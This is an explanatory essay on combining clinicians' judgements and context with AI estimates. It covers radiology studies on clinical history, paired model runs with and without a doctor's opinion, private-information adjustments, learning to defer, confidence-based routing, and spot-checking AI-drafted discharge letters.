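Medical researchers have tested the effect of withholding context more thoroughly. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same people read the same tests twice, once with information about the patient and once without. Overall, the information made them more accurate, and it never made them significantly less accurate. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information.

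A newer review by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reached a similar conclusion, though it rated the typical study at only 4 out of 9 for quality. Some of the studies gave readers a tentative diagnosis, much like the emergency doctor's sentence. In one, by Berbaum and colleagues (1988), the suggested diagnosis helped radiologists find complex abnormalities on chest X-rays but not simple nodules.

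Berbaum and colleagues (1994) directly tested the timing of the patient's history by having nine readers look at 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.675 without the history and 0.745 when they read it first. When they got the history only after viewing the X-ray, the score was 0.693, not significantly better than with no history. A history seems to help largely because readers then know where to look, and most of that help is lost if it comes after they have finished looking. This is a serious objection to withholding context until the end.

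Wrong or suggestive histories can still do harm. In a study of CT scans, five requests contained incorrect information, and three of the resulting reports became less accurate. In a small study of chest X-rays, a suggestive history raised the share of abnormalities that doctors spotted from 38% to 84%, but all nine false alarms were findings the history had suggested.

The reviews may overstate the benefit for a different reason. A radiologist who has seen an alarming mammogram is more likely to call a vague shadow on an ultrasound cancer. The ultrasound reading then looks more accurate, but some of the improvement only repeats what the mammogram already showed. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes comparing the combined accuracy of both tests when the ultrasound is read with and without the mammogram on view. In a study of women with breast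 symptoms, seeing the mammogram appeared to improve ultrasound readings by 4.6%, but the difference in combined accuracy was much smaller.

A blind reading may lose little information if someone later combines it properly with the history, but it loses more if the reader needs the history to know where to look and nobody looks again.

### Running the AI twice

A radiologist who has read a patient's history can't go back to not knowing it, but an AI model can be run again without it. Software can give the model the chart alone and save its answer, then start a fresh run with both the chart and the doctor's opinion. The opinion can then guide what the model looks for in the second run without affecting the first.

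The difference between the two answers shows how much weight the AI gave the opinion:

implied likelihood ratio = odds with the opinion ÷ odds without it

If the AI answers 20% from the chart alone and 60% when it also sees the doctor's suspicion, its odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so it has given the suspicion a likelihood ratio of 6. If the hospital's records support a ratio of 4 for the doctor's suspicions, the answer should have been 50%.

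Researchers such as Lopez and colleagues already study models by comparing answers with and without an opinion. An everyday tool could do the same and show the user both answers. This would help even without any records, because the doctor knows where the suspicion came from. A doctor who sees "20% from the chart, 60% with your suspicion" can go back to the 20% if the suspicion was only a guess, or tell the AI about the swollen calf that prompted it. If the tool shows only the 60%, the doctor may take it as independent confirmation and become more certain.

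A user's message often mixes observations with opinions, so it may take three runs to separate them: one with only the chart, one that adds the swollen calf, and one that also adds the doctor's opinion. If the doctor's opinion rests only on the chart and the calf, but the third estimate is much higher than the second, the AI has counted the same evidence twice.

Paired runs preserve the opinion and show its effect, unlike a method that only rewrites the question to remove the opinion. But they at least double the computing, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so small differences mean little unless the software repeats each run several times. The first run may also not be fully blind, because removing "I think" doesn't remove the doctor's choice of which facts to mention. Seeing both answers might confuse some users or lead them to pick the one they prefer, and studies that test only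 the models can't rule this out.

### Asking what the AI is missing

Instead of asking people for a conclusion, a system can ask how far its own answer should move to account for what only they know. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call this the private information adjustment. To see why it might work better, let X be what the data imply and U the effect of the person's private information. Then

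forecast = X + U + error in reading the data + error in judging the private information

adjustment = U + error in judging the private information

The algorithm already has the data X, so the person only needs to supply U, the information it lacks. A full forecast would also include the person's inconsistency in reading X, which the algorithm handles better.

Suppose promotions and other events typically move a product's sales by 20 units up or down. A planner typically misreads past sales by 30 units and misjudges the effect of the events by 10. If nothing else affects sales, an algorithm that ignores the planner is typically off by 20 units. The best possible use of the planner's forecast cuts this error to about 17 units, and the best possible use of the planner's adjustment cuts it to about 9.

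The advantage disappears if people read the data with perfect consistency. It also shrinks if they judge their private information erratically, because an adjustment doesn't remove that error. Ibrahim and colleagues proved these results in simple models and found support for them in experiments with students and online workers.

People who make the final forecast themselves seem to need similar help. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment with 20 products in which people's habit of averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions raised errors by 20% to 61%. One reason may be that people don't know what the algorithm has already taken into account. When the researchers showed them which features it used, without explaining how it worked, errors fell by 25%. In another experiment, the researchers steered people away from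 averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

The AI could list the main facts it has used and ask the emergency doctor, "Does anything not listed here make an embolism seem more or less likely?" It should ask before showing its own estimate, or the doctor may anchor on it. The doctor can mention the swollen calf, or just answer "somewhat more likely" if it's a gut feeling they can't explain.

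This question leaves out one of the two sources of an informative prior. A doctor who has seen nothing new but reads the chart better than the AI would have nothing to report. The radiologists who cleared patients that every algorithm had misjudged were in that position. It is also hard to tell which facts the AI used from a long medical record, because it may have had access to a fact on page 30 that didn't affect its answer.

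### Choosing whose answer to use

Combining two judgements sometimes gives worse results than relying on one. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions because they combined those predictions badly with their own judgements. According to an earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless someone can correct those mistakes, the best system gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

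In *learning to defer*, a system learns from past cases which ones to answer itself and which to pass to a person. In the simplest version, it passes on a case when

P(person is right | case) > P(AI is right | case)

*Confidence-based routing* is easier to set up because it uses only the AI's confidence. The AI keeps the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and hands the rest to people. Google DeepMind's 2025 work on human-AI complementarity applies this to AI oversight, using the AI's confidence to choose between its ratings and people's.

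A handover rule that ignores the person's accuracy can give a case to whoever is less likely to get it right. If an AI hands over every case where its confidence is below 80%, it will hand over one it is 70% sure of even if doctors get only 60% of such cases right, and keep one it is 90% sure of even if doctors get 95% right. Learning to defer avoids both mistakes, but it needs records of how people did on similar cases and retraining when the staff or the model changes.

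Both methods have another problem when a person knows something the AI doesn't. An AI may be 95% sure that a patient has no embolism because the chart doesn't mention the patient's swollen calf. A more misleading chart can make the AI more confident, so the case never reaches the doctor who could correct the mistake. People therefore need a way to take over cases that the system hasn't referred to them.

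When either the AI or the doctor decides a case alone, the other's information about it is discarded. Alur and colleagues' method for cases an algorithm can't tell apart discards less because it uses information from both.

Another option is to give advice selectively. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that offers advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. Such a system might have kept the radiologists from seeing the uncertain predictions that made them less accurate. But if the AI usually flags embolisms, a doctor may take its silence as a sign that there isn't one.

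### Chats, hospitals and review of AI output

In a one-off chat, the AI has no record of how often this doctor is right and can't make the doctor commit to an answer first. Paired runs and a question about what the chart leaves out suit this setting best. The AI might reply that it estimates a probability of about 20% from the chart alone, that the doctor's suspicion would raise this, and that the size of the increase depends on what prompted the suspicion. Users can do something similar by asking the question without their opinion in one chat and with it in another. Both methods take longer than a direct answer, so they make more sense for a possible embolism than for a choice of restaurant.

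A hospital can work out how to weigh a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk against an AI's, because it sees the same doctors many times and learns what happened to their patients. The AI would estimate the risk from the chart and save its answer. Before seeing that answer, the doctor would enter a probability and anything relevant that the chart leaves out. A formula fitted to past cases would then combine the two probabilities, and the doctor would see all three numbers and make the decision.

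The formula matters because the veterinary radiologists rarely revised their diagnoses. If the hospital relied on the doctor to combine the two estimates, much of the AI's information might go unused. A formula can also correct for habits such as the intensive care staff's pessimism. For a doctor with few past cases, it can start from the average for all the hospital's doctors and give the individual's record more weight as that record grows.

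This takes the doctor time, which is scarce in an emergency department. The hospital could ask only when an answer might change the treatment, that is, when the expected boundary regret is above zero. It would also have to keep checking the formula, because doctors may enter higher probabilities once they notice that higher numbers lead to faster scans.

When people review an AI's output, the AI's answer might anchor them. If one AI drafts 1,000 discharge letters, a second AI rates each for accuracy, and a nurse has time to check about 200, confidence-based routing would send the nurse the letters the second AI is unsure about. The nurse should judge each letter against the patient's record before seeing the AI's rating, since agreement with a rating already on the screen is weak evidence that the letter is accurate. If the system shows passages from the record, it should include any that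 count against the letter, because a supporting passage can make even an inaccurate letter convincing.

Routing alone would miss the AI's confident mistakes. If it is unsure about 100 of the letters and wrong about 2% of the other 900, then 18 bad letters go out unchecked. The nurse should spend the remaining time on 100 letters chosen at random from the 900. On average, that would catch only two of the bad ones, but over several months the nurse would learn how often the AI is wrong when it is sure.
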